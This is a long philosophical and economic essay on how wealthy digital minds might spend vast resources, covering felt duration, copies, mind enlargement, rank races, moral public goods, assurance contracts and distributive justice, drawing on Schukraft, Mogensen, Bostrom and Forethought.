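Schukraft (2020), in *The Subjective Experience of Time*, a report on animal welfare for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues that the value of an experience depends on its felt duration rather than on clock time. If two people get the same electric shock and one feels it more intensely, her pain is worse, and Schukraft sees no reason to treat duration differently from intensity. He distinguishes felt duration from people's estimates of time. A boring day may seem to drag, but songs don't sound slower that day. *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) gives a shorter argument, that two experiences have the same value if they feel exactly the same.

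Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), doubts that felt duration matters in itself. He thinks our idea of it is vague, and that it looks unimportant once we have a theory of it. On one theory, time feels slow when our thoughts run fast compared with events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop. But thinking faster does not make a pain worse unless the thoughts also make it hurt more. On another theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if it contains more of them. Mogensen finds only speculative reasons why the number of frames would matter. The most general is that people may be unconscious between frames, in which case a faster mind might have shorter gaps, and experience would fill more of each hour.

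This would limit how much pleasure a mind can gain by running faster. If each frame normally lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap lasts *y*, then closing the gaps completely multiplies the experience in an hour by 1 + *y*/*x*. With frames of 10 milliseconds and gaps of 90, the maximum gain is tenfold. An owner who ran her mind 1,000 times faster would then pay 1,000 times as much per calendar year for at most ten times as much pleasure. Nobody knows what *x* and *y* are, but a millionfold gain would be possible only if experience filled about a millionth of our waking lives.

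Many people resist this conclusion because of a thought experiment in which probes record everything that happens in Simone's brain from birth to death. Computers then replay the recording, sometimes in under an hour and sometimes over decades. Each replay performs the same computation and, if digital minds can be conscious, creates a person with exactly Simone's experiences. None of these people could tell how fast she was running, so it seems their lives must be equally pleasant.

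Mogensen replies that two experiences can be indistinguishable without being equally good or bad. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for either one second or two. Every moment of the longer pain matches a moment of the shorter one, so the mind could never tell which it was having, but he holds that the longer pain is surely worse. This objection is weaker than it seems, because it depends on how fast the mind runs. If the mind runs at the same speed in both cases, the longer pain also lasts twice as long in subjective time, and Schukraft would agree that it is worse. If the mind runs at half speed during the longer pain, that pain is not obviously worse.

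Mogensen's reply to Schukraft's analogy is more convincing. In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, he uses the example of touching a hot stove. The intensity and length of the pain matter, rather than the stove's temperature or how long the hand stayed on it. But we can accept both points and still time the pain with a clock. Schukraft put the chance of morally relevant differences in subjective time between species at about 70%. Mogensen suggests 10% to 30% and would give much less weight to fast digital minds.

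If clock time is what counts, a self-interested owner should run her mind as slowly as she can. This is what 1,000 subjective years would be worth to her on each view:

| Speed (human = 1) | Calendar years | Value if subjective time counts | Value if clock time counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 million |

At the slowest speed that Hanson thinks sensible, one second of pleasure would stretch over about 317 years and be worth as much as three centuries of ordinary pleasure. This conclusion seems much harder to accept than the principle Mogensen criticises. Mogensen might avoid it by denying that a slowed mind's experience fills the whole time. As one of his readers pointed out, slowing a chip's clock only lengthens the pauses between signals, and a pause may contain no experience.

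Mogensen's argument is also mainly about pain and pleasure. Much of what people want from a longer life, such as writing novels or understanding physics, depends on how much thinking they get done, and a faster mind gets more done by any given date. So a self-interested person probably gains from speed. But she could have had the same subjective years by living longer, so if boredom or fading concern limits the value of a million-year life, it also limits the value of a million subjective years lived in twenty calendar years.

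### Copies

Derek Parfit imagined an operation in which surgeons put each half of a person's brain into a different body, and both resulting people wake up with her memories and character. They can't both be her, because they are two people and she was one, and neither has a better claim than the other. Parfit concluded that she doesn't strictly survive, but that she should regard the operation as about as good as surviving, because her relation to each of them contains everything worth having in ordinary survival.

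That is far from twice as good. Suppose one of the resulting people will have 100 good years and the other 60. If the woman adds the two lives, the operation is worth 160 good years to her. If she treats it as an equal chance of waking up as either person, it is worth 80, and she would rather live 100 years undivided. If she only wants somebody to carry on her life, no matter how many people do, it is worth 100. The linear argument for copies depends on the first answer, and Parfit's case doesn't show that this answer is right.

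Adding the lives together has surprising results for someone whose concern for her future fades. If it fades by 10% per century, even an endless life is worth only 1,000 good years to her. But every copy starts out as closely connected to her as she will be to herself tomorrow, so she could avoid the ceiling by living many short lives at once. Here are three ways of using a million subjective years:

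| Use of the years | Value if she adds up the lives | Value if she averages them |
|---|---|---|
| One mind for a million years | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 copies for 1,000 years each | 651,000 | 651 |
| 10,000 copies for 100 years each | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Someone who adds up the lives of her copies should prefer 10,000 copies that each die after a century to any single life, however long. Few people who hoped to live for a very long time would be happy with that exchange. This suggests that self-interested people don't ordinarily add up copies the way they add up years.

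Her reasons also change once a copy exists. Before she is copied, she can expect two people to remember being her. But afterwards, the woman who paid for the copy doesn't feel what it feels and will never remember its life, so self-interest would give her no more reason to pay its monthly electricity bill than to pay an identical twin's rent. She would have to commit the money in advance, or care about her copies as people care about their families.

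One reply is that a new copy resembles her much more than she will resemble herself in 50,000 years. Bostrom and Shulman make a similar comparison when they suggest that related copies of an AI might share rights and responsibilities, as one person's earlier and later selves do. If resemblance were all that mattered, she should care more about the copy than about her distant self. But she will gradually turn into her distant self and never into the copy. Someone who thinks this gradual connection is what matters can want a very long life without wanting copies.

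#### Identical copies

If two copies think and feel exactly the same things, it isn't clear that they count as two lives. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Bostrom argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than one. He finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. He also suggests that a partly duplicated brain could have a fractional number of experiences, between one and two.

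In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines a person who learns that she lives in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running in perfect step. The organisation that runs them is almost out of money. It can shut down 99 copies and keep one running, or take a bet with a 1% chance of saving all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. Both options save one copy on average, so someone who values each additional copy as much as the first should be indifferent. Wei Dai prefers to keep one copy for certain, and he guesses that most people would too.

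Explaining this by ordinary risk aversion, as one reader did, still means that value isn't linear in the number of copies. People turn down fair bets with money because their first $100 does more for them than their last. If the same reason applies to copies, each extra copy is worth less than the one before.

Another reader asked what would happen if somebody else were certain to keep 50 more copies running. The two options then seem about equally good to him, as they should if copies have linear value. But they would also seem equally good to someone who only cares that at least one copy survives, since that is now guaranteed. It would be more revealing to ask what a purely self-interested person would pay to keep the 100 copies running when the other 50 were safe. She might well pay nothing, because she would never notice any difference. That doesn't prove that the copies are worthless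 to her, since she wouldn't notice dying in her sleep either. But dying, unlike losing the copies, would deprive her of a future.

If Bostrom is right that two identical brains have twice as much experience as one, a utilitarian who wants more pleasure in the world has a reason to pay for the second brain. A self-interested person has a reason to pay for it only if she counts the second brain's pleasure as her own, even though she will never be aware of that brain, and adds it to the pleasure she already has. Someone could have that preference, and Forethought's example of self-sims assumes it, but it is more unusual than wanting to live longer.

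#### What copies are useful for

Copies that lead different lives have more obvious uses. When an online poll asked how long people would dig trenches with a pickaxe to create an extra copy of themselves, one respondent said he wanted at least 11 copies, each doing a different kind of work. Another said he would no longer have to wonder whether he could have been a good composer. Copies would also serve as backups. If a disaster had an independent 10% chance of destroying each copy, the chance that at least one survived would be 90% with one copy, 99% with two and 99.9% with three. For all of these uses, the benefit of adding another copy shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows.

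Having copies would be much more like having a longer life if the copies could merge their memories. A reader of Hanson's blog compared making a copy for fun, and never sharing its memories, to having extra years of fun and then forgetting them. With merging, a woman might remember a thousand holidays that she took in the same week. It is unclear whether merging is possible, and a single mind would need room for all those memories.

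### Larger minds

In the discussion of L Rudolf L's essay, the commenter who expected people to turn planets into computing power thought they would use it to improve themselves. Today people can use their intelligence to earn money, but they can't use money to become much more intelligent. He expected this to reverse after AGI, when machines would earn the money and people could use it to buy intelligence, knowledge, willpower, energy, a happier temperament and more waking hours. He thought a billionaire might give up everything he owned to be 300% more intelligent and have 100% more energy.

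That seems plausible, but it only shows that the first improvements would be valuable. Some other improvements have obvious limits. A person who sleeps eight hours a night would gain 50% more waking time if she no longer needed sleep, and no amount of money could add to that. A happier temperament might require a change to her software rather than vast amounts of hardware. These changes would make all her years better, and so make further years more worth buying, but a modest fortune might pay for them.

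Intelligence is more likely to need a lot of computation, though its benefits may grow slowly. A chess program that looks one move further ahead has to examine several times as many positions, so its foresight grows roughly with the logarithm of its computing power. Suppose a mind works the same way, and gains one point of ability each time its computing power grows tenfold:

| Computing power (human brain = 1) | Points gained | Points gained with twice the computing |
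|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 1 million | 6 | 6.3 |
| 100 trillion | 14 | 14.3 |

The last row is an equal share of the solar system's computing. Someone with half that share would still get 98% of the gain in ability, so Kokotajlo's intuition that half a planet is nearly as good as a whole one would be right for a person who spent their wealth this way.

She might benefit more from each point than from the one before. If each point made her life twice as good, doubling her computing power would make it 23% better. But her benefit would be proportional to computing power only if each point made her life ten times as good.

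Ability might also grow in jumps. The writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever have a human insight. If it wouldn't, some of the best things in life may need a mind above a certain size, and a mind much larger than ours might enjoy things we can't imagine. An owner just below such a threshold would gain a great deal from a little more wealth. But this would support the linear argument only if new thresholds kept appearing however large her mind became, and the benefits of crossing them grew about as fast as the cost.

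Money spent on a larger mind also can't be spent on a longer life. Suppose that running costs are proportional to size, that a year in a human-sized mind is worth 1, and that each tenfold increase in size adds a point of ability, which makes a year worth 1 more. A fortune that could run a human-sized mind for a million years could run a mind ten times larger for 100,000 years, each worth 2. The larger mind's life would be worth 200,000 in total, compared with a million for the human-sized mind, so the owner should stay human-sized as long as further years keep their value. If she would tire of life after 1,000 years at any size, she should instead spend the fortune on a mind 1,000 times larger, which would make those years worth 4,000 in total. Doubling her fortune would then add only about 300. On these assumptions, enlargement is mainly for people who have run out of good uses for time,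 and its benefits diminish as the mind grows.

Enlarging a person's mind might also make her a different person. If she paid to make her mind a million times larger in a week, she might then have less in common with her earlier self than an ordinary adult has with her childhood self.

### Being ahead of others

People also want intelligence and wealth in order to have more than others, a desire Keynes thought might be insatiable. A woman who wants the largest mind in the solar system can't be satisfied by any fixed size, because a rival could always buy a larger one. She would be satisfied if her rivals stopped growing, but she has a use for more computing power as long as they keep buying it.

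However, her gain is always somebody else's loss. If every mind in the solar system doubled in size, nobody's rank would change. The race for rank can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose that being ahead is worth 100 good years to each of two rivals, and that each one's chance of being ahead equals her share of their total spending on the contest. Each does best to spend 25 good years on it. Each then has an even chance of winning, as she would if neither had spent anything. Ten rivals would together spend 90 good years competing for a prize worth 100. So the desire for rank can make wealthy people's demand for resources endless, but it gives no reason to think that more resources would make them better off as a group.

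Digital minds could avoid some of this waste by competing at different things. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, one group of boys at a summer camp prided itself on being tough and the other on being pious, so both could feel superior. This would be harder for digital minds if a larger mind were better at nearly everything.

The commenter who wrote about buying intelligence thought that people would have to compete to enlarge their minds even if they didn't care about rank. Those who enlarged their minds would gain influence, which would let them pay for further enlargement, until nobody else could catch up. He expected them eventually to crush everyone else or take the resources they needed. The first improvements would be modest, more like curing diseases than adding new abilities, so he thought people with enough money would briefly be able to secure their own future.

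Even a small advantage in returns could create a large gap in wealth. If people with enlarged minds earned 6% a year on their investments and everyone else earned 5%, a fortune in the first group would outgrow an equal fortune in the second by a factor of 2.6 in a century and about 13,000 in a thousand years. Growth may not last a thousand years, but Bostrom and Shulman describe a related danger that wouldn't take that long. A society that expands into space first could grow until its military dominance is overwhelming, and then coerce the others with little loss to itself.

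The prediction is weaker for individuals, because a person can hire intelligence without enlarging her own mind. If AI advisers are equally good for everyone, someone with an ordinary mind might earn the same return as someone with an enormous one, without the extra running costs. If enlarging her mind raised her annual return by one percentage point but cost 1% of her wealth each year, she would gain nothing financially.

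People who fell behind wouldn't necessarily lose what they had, either. The owners of large minds would have to worry about still larger ones, so they might have good reason to support laws that protect weaker owners. Those laws might fail, especially if one person or group became much more powerful than the rest combined. If they did, a self-interested person who had always been happy with a human-sized mind might buy a larger one for protection, and the size she needed would depend on what her rivals bought.

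## A million galaxy owners: whether great wealth goes to shared aims

A galaxy owner could spend everything she has on a longer life, copies of herself or a larger mind, but most people also want some things for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty. Optimists about great wealth expect these moral desires to eventually outweigh selfish ones, because the benefit of further spending on them diminishes more slowly.

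Suppose that a woman's benefit from spending *x* on herself is ln *x*, and that each unit she gives to moral aims adds one millionth, however much she has already given. Her next unit on herself adds 1/*x*, which is more than a millionth until she has spent a million. Everything after that goes to moral aims:

| Wealth | Spent on herself | Given to moral aims | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 0 | 0% |
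| 10 million | 1 million | 9 million | 90% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 999 million | 99.9% |

If she were half as altruistic, she would keep two million for herself instead of one million, which hardly changes what someone with a billion gives away. Her selfish want is logarithmic here, so it never saturates, but it only has to flatten faster than her moral want for her to give most of her wealth away.

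A selfish want whose returns never diminish would reverse the result. If each unit she spent on extra years of digital life added two millionths, she would give nothing away, no matter how rich she became.

### Patience and altruism

*Why might the future be good?* (2013), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that selection favours patience. Patient investors end up with more money, and people who care about the future may have more children as a way to influence it. Christiano therefore expects the most influential people in a thousand years to be those whose predecessors cared what would happen then. He expects desires about one's own life to mostly die out, at least on a narrow view of personal identity. He thinks people's desires about the distant future are mostly altruistic, partly because they think about it in a more high-minded way than they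 think about next week. Saturation plays only a small part in his argument, through his remark that people's concern tends to become more universal as they meet their basic needs.

Christiano argues that altruists need not lose out to people who only want to expand, because someone who wants a universe full of happy people has as much reason to gather resources first as someone who wants a universe full of copies of himself. Both can expand as fast as possible and decide how to use the galaxies once nobody can reach any more of them. But the altruist needs to make sure that whoever settles the last galaxy still shares her aims.

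Digital minds make the link between patience and altruism much weaker. A person who expects to die at ninety has no selfish use for money in a thousand years, so anyone who saves for that date probably cares about other people. But someone who hopes to live for a million years has selfish reasons to be patient. *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill of Forethought, similarly notes that people who don't discount the future may simply be self-interested over a long period. It adds that selection for patience takes time. If people divide up the galaxies soon, impatient owners will get their share before selection has had much effect.

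### Which want flattens most slowly

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept part of the argument from abundance. They expect that if people decide deliberately how to use the universe, most of it will go to whichever wants have returns that diminish most slowly. But they see no guarantee that those wants will be moral. Besides the endless bliss, copies or galaxies mentioned earlier, a person might want more galaxy-sized art installations than her rival has, or hold an ideology that absorbs any amount of money and does nobody any good.

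They conclude that people will probably spend a larger share of resources on altruism than they do today, but that this is not a strong reason to expect most resources to go to it. Their rough guess is that if 1% of people had altruistic wants, altruists might make up about 10% of people with roughly linear wants, and the rest would compete with them for resources. Linear wants are rare today and more common among altruists, but wealth could reveal them in many other people, who would discover what they still wanted after buying everything else.

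### What billionaires do with their money

Today's billionaires are the closest thing to a test of whether great wealth goes to shared aims. Moorhouse and MacAskill put their total wealth at about $16 trillion. If it earns 5% a year after inflation, it yields $800 billion annually. Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the longer essay, MacAskill says that billionaires give barely a larger share of their wealth than the middle class does.

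The $50 billion is an indirect estimate. According to Forethought's notes, people with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth. If billionaires gave the same share of their wealth as the rest of the group, they gave $40 billion to $50 billion that year. This total may be roughly right, but it can't be used to test whether people give a larger share as their wealth rises from $30 million to many billions, because it assumes the share stays the same.

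The 6% is also a share of income, and billionaires probably save most of their income. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that giving may be 20% to 50% of what billionaires spend. If so, they spend between $100 billion and $250 billion a year in total and save at least $550 billion. Few people on ordinary incomes give away a fifth of what they spend.

Whether great wealth goes to shared aims therefore depends on what happens to the savings. A billionaire who had run out of selfish wants and planned to leave her fortune to charity would look the same in these figures as one who planned to leave it to her children or enjoyed watching it grow. So the figures are decent evidence that great wealth doesn't make people give most of it away quickly, but we can't infer much from them about whether selfish wants saturate.

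Even if today's billionaires were very generous, that would be little evidence of how digital minds would spend their wealth, because a billionaire today can't buy another thousand years of life. She may have already bought the things that benefit her most. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect better technology to give rich people more ways to spend money on themselves, so a galaxy owner may be less likely than a billionaire today to put wealth toward shared aims.

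### A million owners and one shared aim

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) argues that people might choose to spend nearly everything on shared moral aims, even if the pessimists are right that everyone's returns from spending diminish most slowly for a selfish want.

Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. An owner can fill hers with simulations of herself ("self-sims") or with a consensus good, such as civilisations of happy people. She values a galaxy of her own self-sims at 1,000, a galaxy of the consensus good at 1, whoever's galaxy it is, and other people's self-sims at nothing. The example assumes only that she wants self-sims, and it is doubtful whether they would make her life any better.

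If the owners decide separately, they all choose self-sims, and each gets a value of 1,000. If they all agree to fund the consensus good instead, each gets a million galaxies of it, which she values at 1,000,000. The agreement gives each owner a thousand times as much value, even if she remains just as selfish.

The agreement works because there are so many owners. With only 500, each would get 500 from the consensus good and would prefer her self-sims. The break-even point is 1,000 owners, the ratio between the two values. Forethought therefore has a reason other than fairness to spread ownership widely.

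This result is more hopeful than Moorhouse and MacAskill's 2025 view of trade. They thought people with linear wants would rarely gain much from compromise. Two people who worship different gods both care about worship, but they can't build a temple that satisfies both. Even when a compromise exists, its benefits are limited. Suppose one owner wants pleasure and another wants freedom, and they can fill both galaxies with lives that are almost perfect by either standard. Each then gets nearly two galaxies' worth of what she wants instead of one, so trade at most doubles her benefit. A hundredfold gain would require a hundred owners and a kind of life that was nearly ideal by each owner's standard. A consensus good avoids this difficulty because everyone already values the same thing.

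Forethought traces the underlying idea to Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Friedman was distressed by poverty, and benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid. He concluded that people might be willing to contribute if everyone else did, but not otherwise. In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) used the same reasoning to argue that rich nobles who cared very little about peasants might still want a heavy tax on nobles.

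For example, suppose that a coin is worth 1,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, and that each noble cares 10,000 times less about a peasant than about himself. Giving a coin to a peasant is worth only a tenth of what it costs the noble, so he keeps it. But a tax of one coin on each of 100 nobles sends 100 coins to peasants. Each noble values that at ten coins and pays only one, so he votes for the tax.

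### Ten billion people and three kinds of spending

Forethought's fuller model adds the consensus good to the earlier example of a person who divides her money between basics and self-sims. Her utility is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + 0.000000000005*g*

where *x* is what she spends on basics, *y* is what she spends on self-sims, and *g* is what everyone together spends on the consensus good. A dollar of self-sims is worth five billion times as much to her as a dollar of the consensus good. The world has $100 trillion and 10 billion people, so an equal share is $10,000.

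| Who owns the money | Basics | Self-sims | Consensus good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who act separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

As before, the ruler and the people who act separately each spend $400 on basics and the rest on self-sims, because a dollar spent on the consensus good is always worth far less to them than a dollar spent on either. Spreading out the money changes only how many people buy $400 of basics.

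When everyone contributes together, each dollar a person gives up brings $10 billion to the consensus good, which is worth 0.05 to her. A dollar of self-sims is worth half as much, so she buys none. After the first $100, another dollar of basics is also worth less than 0.05, so she cuts her spending on basics from $400 to $100 and puts the other $9,900 into the consensus good.

Her utility rises from 260 to 505, a much smaller gain than in the million-owner example, because 10 billion people is only twice the number needed to make the consensus good worthwhile. If the same $100 trillion belonged to 4 billion people, a dollar from each would be worth only 0.02 to her, and they would spend none of the money on the consensus good instead of 99% of it.

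The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much more people will value their own projects than shared ones, which nobody knows. Forethought considers it quite plausible that the ratio will be a few thousand or a few million, and somewhat plausible that it will be in the billions. If it is a few thousand, as many owners as a small country has people would be more than enough, but if it is a hundred billion, everyone alive today would be too few.

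Above the threshold, greater altruism adds little to spending on the consensus good. If everyone in the model cared ten times as much about that good, each person would cut their spending on basics to $1, but total spending on the consensus good would rise only from $99 trillion to $99.99 trillion. Forethought infers that influencing what people's shared aims are may be more important than influencing how strongly they hold them.

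### Free-riding and taxes

Each person would do even better if everyone else paid and she didn't. Suppose one woman leaves the agreement and spends her $10,000 on basics and self-sims, which gives her 260. Everyone else's spending on the consensus good still gives her 495, so she ends up with 755 instead of 505. Her missing contribution reduces the consensus good by one part in 10 billion, which nobody would notice. But everyone has the same incentive to leave, and if they all do, each ends up with only 260.

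Governments solve this problem today by making people pay. A galaxy owner who would never fund the consensus good on her own might vote for a tax of 100%, because in the vote she is choosing between 1,000 and 1,000,000. Forethought therefore favours wide ownership together with a government that can tax people to fund the shared aims they vote for. It is wary of futures in which individuals completely control their own resources, or in which millions of independent states have no way to make each other contribute.

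Taxes have drawbacks, too. A minority may have to pay for something it doesn't value, and a government strong enough to tax galaxies could use that power for other purposes. A tax collector might also take millions of years to reach settlers who have left for another galaxy, so people would probably have to make binding arrangements before they left. Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise imagine most bargaining taking place before widespread settlement, with people trading claims to resources that nobody has reached yet.

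Social pressure can replace taxes in small groups, but Forethought doubts that it works well beyond hundreds or thousands of people. Voluntary contracts look more promising, since superintelligent AI might make them easy to write and impossible to break. In an assurance contract, people agree to pay only if enough others do. One stubborn or confused person can stop a contract that requires everyone to sign, but lowering the threshold to 90% gives each person a reason to hope that the others will reach it without her.

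Forethought calculates how often such a contract would succeed when each person has one chance to sign and can't see what the others do. It assumes a 90% threshold and a contribution of one dollar each:

| Number of people | Value of the consensus good compared with self-sims | Chance that the contract succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 33% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 99% |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 0.001% |

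In the last row, each signer would pay one dollar for something worth $900 to her, yet the contract almost never succeeds. With so many people, a single signature is so unlikely to decide the result that even a $900 benefit isn't enough reason to sign. But the calculation covers only one round, and people who could watch each other over many rounds might do better. Forethought has spent less time on that possibility.

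Digital minds could also cheat in a way that humans can't. If an organiser asks only those who care about the consensus good to pay, a digital mind could edit itself to stop caring. The organiser would leave that mind out, and the others would fund what it used to want. The organiser might respond by promising to require a contribution from everyone who had ever cared, but then each side would have a reason to commit first. Forethought suspects that this problem may have no solution, and for now it prefers taxes.

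A much more speculative proposal needs neither taxes nor contracts. If the universe is large enough, it may contain a vast number of minds that make decisions much as a galaxy owner does but are too far away ever to meet her. When she funds the consensus good, she gets evidence that they fund it too, and she values what they create. Choosing self-sims instead gives her evidence that they choose their own, which are worthless to her. She can't expect them to contribute while she free-rides, so even a single ruler could have a reason to fund shared aims. Forethought calls this evidential cooperation in large worlds, and thinks a 1% correlation between her decision and theirs might be enough if there are enough of these minds. But the argument works only for people who think evidence about what distant minds do can be a reason for a choice that has no effect on those minds. Many philosophers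 reject that view.

### Wants that break the result

People may not respond to prices as the model assumes. Someone with fixed budget shares might want to spend 6% on moral aims however rich she was, even when coordination makes the consensus good billions of times cheaper. Forethought thinks this describes people today fairly well, because those who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others rarely start giving much more. It would also explain why billionaires don't give a much larger share of their wealth than the middle class does.

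A person could come to give a fixed share of her wealth to shared aims through a kind of bargain between two parts of herself, one that cares only about herself and one that cares only about shared aims. Forethought shows that the two parts can agree on a fixed split if their utility functions have the same shape. If the selfish part's utility is logarithmic in wealth and the moral part's is linear, the moral share grows with wealth. On one version with equal bargaining power, someone with about 8,000 units of wealth would give 87% to shared aims, and someone with 15 million would give 93%.

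Selfish and moral wants may also flatten at the same rate. Suppose that each person's utility is √*x* + 0.1√*g*, where *x* is her spending on herself and *g* is everyone's spending on the consensus good. With 10,000 people, Forethought's equations give these results:

| Who owns the money | Share spent on the consensus good |
|---|---|
| One ruler | 1% |
| 10,000 people who act separately | 0.0001% |
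| 10,000 people who coordinate | 99% |

These shares are the same whether the group owns a village or a galaxy, so greater wealth alone doesn't raise the share that goes to shared aims. Dividing the wealth among people who can't coordinate makes that share much smaller, since 10,000 people have 10,000 sets of selfish wants to satisfy. A reader who thinks taxes on galaxies are unworkable might reasonably conclude from this table that concentrated ownership would be better for shared aims, though it would require a great deal of trust in the ruler.

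If selfish wants stop completely at some threshold, one ruler can spend more on the consensus good than many people would, even if they coordinate. Suppose that each person wants one unit for herself and no more, and that 1,000 people value the consensus good so little that even acting together they would buy their own unit first. With 1,500 units in the world, a ruler would spend 1,499 on the consensus good, and the 1,000 people would together spend 500. With a billion units, the ruler would spend 999,999,999 and the people 999,999,000. In a rich enough future, the difference is too small to matter. The original argument from abundance works best in this case, because everyone soon has nothing else to buy.

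#### What people would fund together

The agreement also works only if people share some aims but not all, because people with identical values would have no need to trade and people with no values in common would have nothing to fund together. Even when values partly overlap, people may prefer to coordinate with those who are most like them. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a unit of spending on her own self-sims at 1, on her nation at 0.01 and on the consensus good at 0.0001. If she has a billion compatriots, a unit from each of them for their nation is worth 10 million to her. A unit from each of all 10 billion people for the consensus good is worth only 1 million to her, so she does better by joining the smaller group.

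A shared aim might not be a good one. People could agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave most of space as a nature reserve, which Forethought regards as a waste. They might fill galaxies with happy minds much like their own when quite different minds could be happier with the same resources. Forethought still thinks coordination is good on balance by most people's standards, because most people's values aren't directly opposed.

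Threats are a more serious danger. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources. A large group that shares an aim may be easier to threaten, since one threat is enough for all of them. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out threats, the value of the future would fall by at most two percentage points for someone who weighs good and bad things equally. For someone who thinks bad things count 100 times as much, the future as a whole would be worse than nothing.

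### Whether linear owners would end up with the galaxies

This matters most if galaxy owners have linear wants. Forethought expects that they will, partly because very rich people will already have satisfied their wants with diminishing returns. It also gives two theoretical reasons, but these support linear moral wants much better than linear selfish ones.

Some philosophers think the value of creating happy lives here shouldn't depend on how many happy lives there are in distant galaxies. According to Forethought, only views that are linear in population satisfy this condition along with some standard technical ones. The other reason applies even to someone who sees diminishing returns to moral value. Suppose she values the total number of happy lives logarithmically, and 100 billion billion already exist. Adding a trillion increases the total by only one part in 100 million, which is too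 little for diminishing returns to matter, so adding two trillion does almost exactly twice as much good by her standards.

Selfish wants don't have this advantage. Someone who values her own years of life logarithmically starts with only a few decades, so diminishing returns set in almost immediately. This difference makes the original argument from abundance more plausible for people who care about the total amount of good in the universe, but not for people who mainly want to feel that they have done their share.

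Forethought also expects owners with linear wants to end up with most of the resources, because they will take risks that others refuse. Suppose an owner can trade a nearby galaxy for ten distant ones, with an even chance that aliens already occupy all ten. An owner with linear wants accepts, because the trade yields five galaxies on average. An owner who gets nearly everything she wants from one galaxy refuses, and would trade her own claims to distant galaxies for the nearby one. After many such trades, the owners with linear wants should have far more on average.

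Forethought states this claim without a model, and the average owner's holdings can be high even when most owners have lost everything. Suppose that all million owners have linear wants, and that each takes ten gambles, with an even chance each time of tripling her holdings or losing everything. If the gambles are independent, the average owner finishes with about 58 galaxies, but only about 980 owners still have any, with about 59,000 each. That is just under the 1,000 owners that the consensus good needs, so each winner would rather fill her galaxies with self-sims. The owners could avoid this by agreeing on a tax before they gambled, or by letting the losers keep their votes.

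## Dividing resources between rich and poor, and between humans and digital minds

The standard economic argument for equality depends on diminishing returns. Suppose Ann owns 10 units of resources, Beth owns 1,000, and each person's benefit is the natural logarithm of what she owns. Moving one unit from Beth to Ann lowers Beth's benefit by about 0.001 and raises Ann's by about 0.095. Further transfers keep increasing the total benefit until they own 505 units each. Economists who accept the argument usually favor much less than full equality, because taxes can discourage work and saving. They need to assume only that a poor person gets more from the next unit than a rich one does, not that equality is good in itself.

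Now suppose Ann and Beth are digital minds who spend everything on subjective years. With the earlier figures, a year costs 18.6 units, 10 for running the mind and 8.6 for everything else. Ann has 18,600 units, enough to buy 1,000 years, and Beth has 18.6 million, enough to buy a million. Moving 18.6 units from Beth to Ann gives Ann one more year and Beth one fewer. Together they get 1,001,000 years however they divide the wealth, so diminishing returns are no longer a reason to redistribute it.

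But the gap between their lives is now as large as the gap between their fortunes. Today, someone 1,000 times richer than her neighbour has a better house and perhaps a few more years of life. Beth and Ann both do best to spend 8.6 units a year on comforts, so Beth's house and her daily life are no better than Ann's, but she lives 1,000 times as many days.

### Four ways to judge the gap

On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most good years, whoever gets them. On the priority view, which Derek Parfit named, a benefit matters more morally the worse off its recipient is. One model gives each life a moral value equal to the square root of its length in good years. An extra year then adds 0.0158 to the moral value of Ann's life and 0.0005 to that of Beth's, so a year for Ann counts about 32 times as much. The extra year would be just as good for Beth as for Ann, so this differs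 from diminishing returns. Beth's year counts for less only because she already has so many. The square root is an arbitrary choice, and with a logarithm Ann's year would count 1,000 times as much.

Egalitarians think that inequality is bad in itself, at least when nobody deserves it. Defenders of sufficiency, such as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, think that what matters is whether everyone has enough. The table compares four divisions, and assumes for the last column that 10,000 years is enough:

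| What happens | Ann's years | Beth's years | Total years | Sum of square roots | Gap in years | Who lacks enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,032 | 999,000 | Ann |
| Equal split | 500,500 | 500,500 | 1,001,000 | 1,415 | 0 | Nobody |
| Transfer that wastes half | 167,000 | 668,000 | 835,000 | 1,226 | 501,000 | Nobody |
| Beth loses her extra years | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 63 | 0 | Both |

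On the total view, an equal split is no better than no transfer, and the wasteful transfer is worse because it destroys 166,000 good years. On the priority view, the wasteful transfer is much better than no transfer. With square-root weights, the priority view would favor taking the first year from Beth even if 96% of it were lost before reaching Ann.

Cutting Beth's life to 1,000 years helps nobody, yet egalitarians have to say it makes the outcome better in one respect. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. Most egalitarians also care how long people live, so they would still reject that outcome overall.

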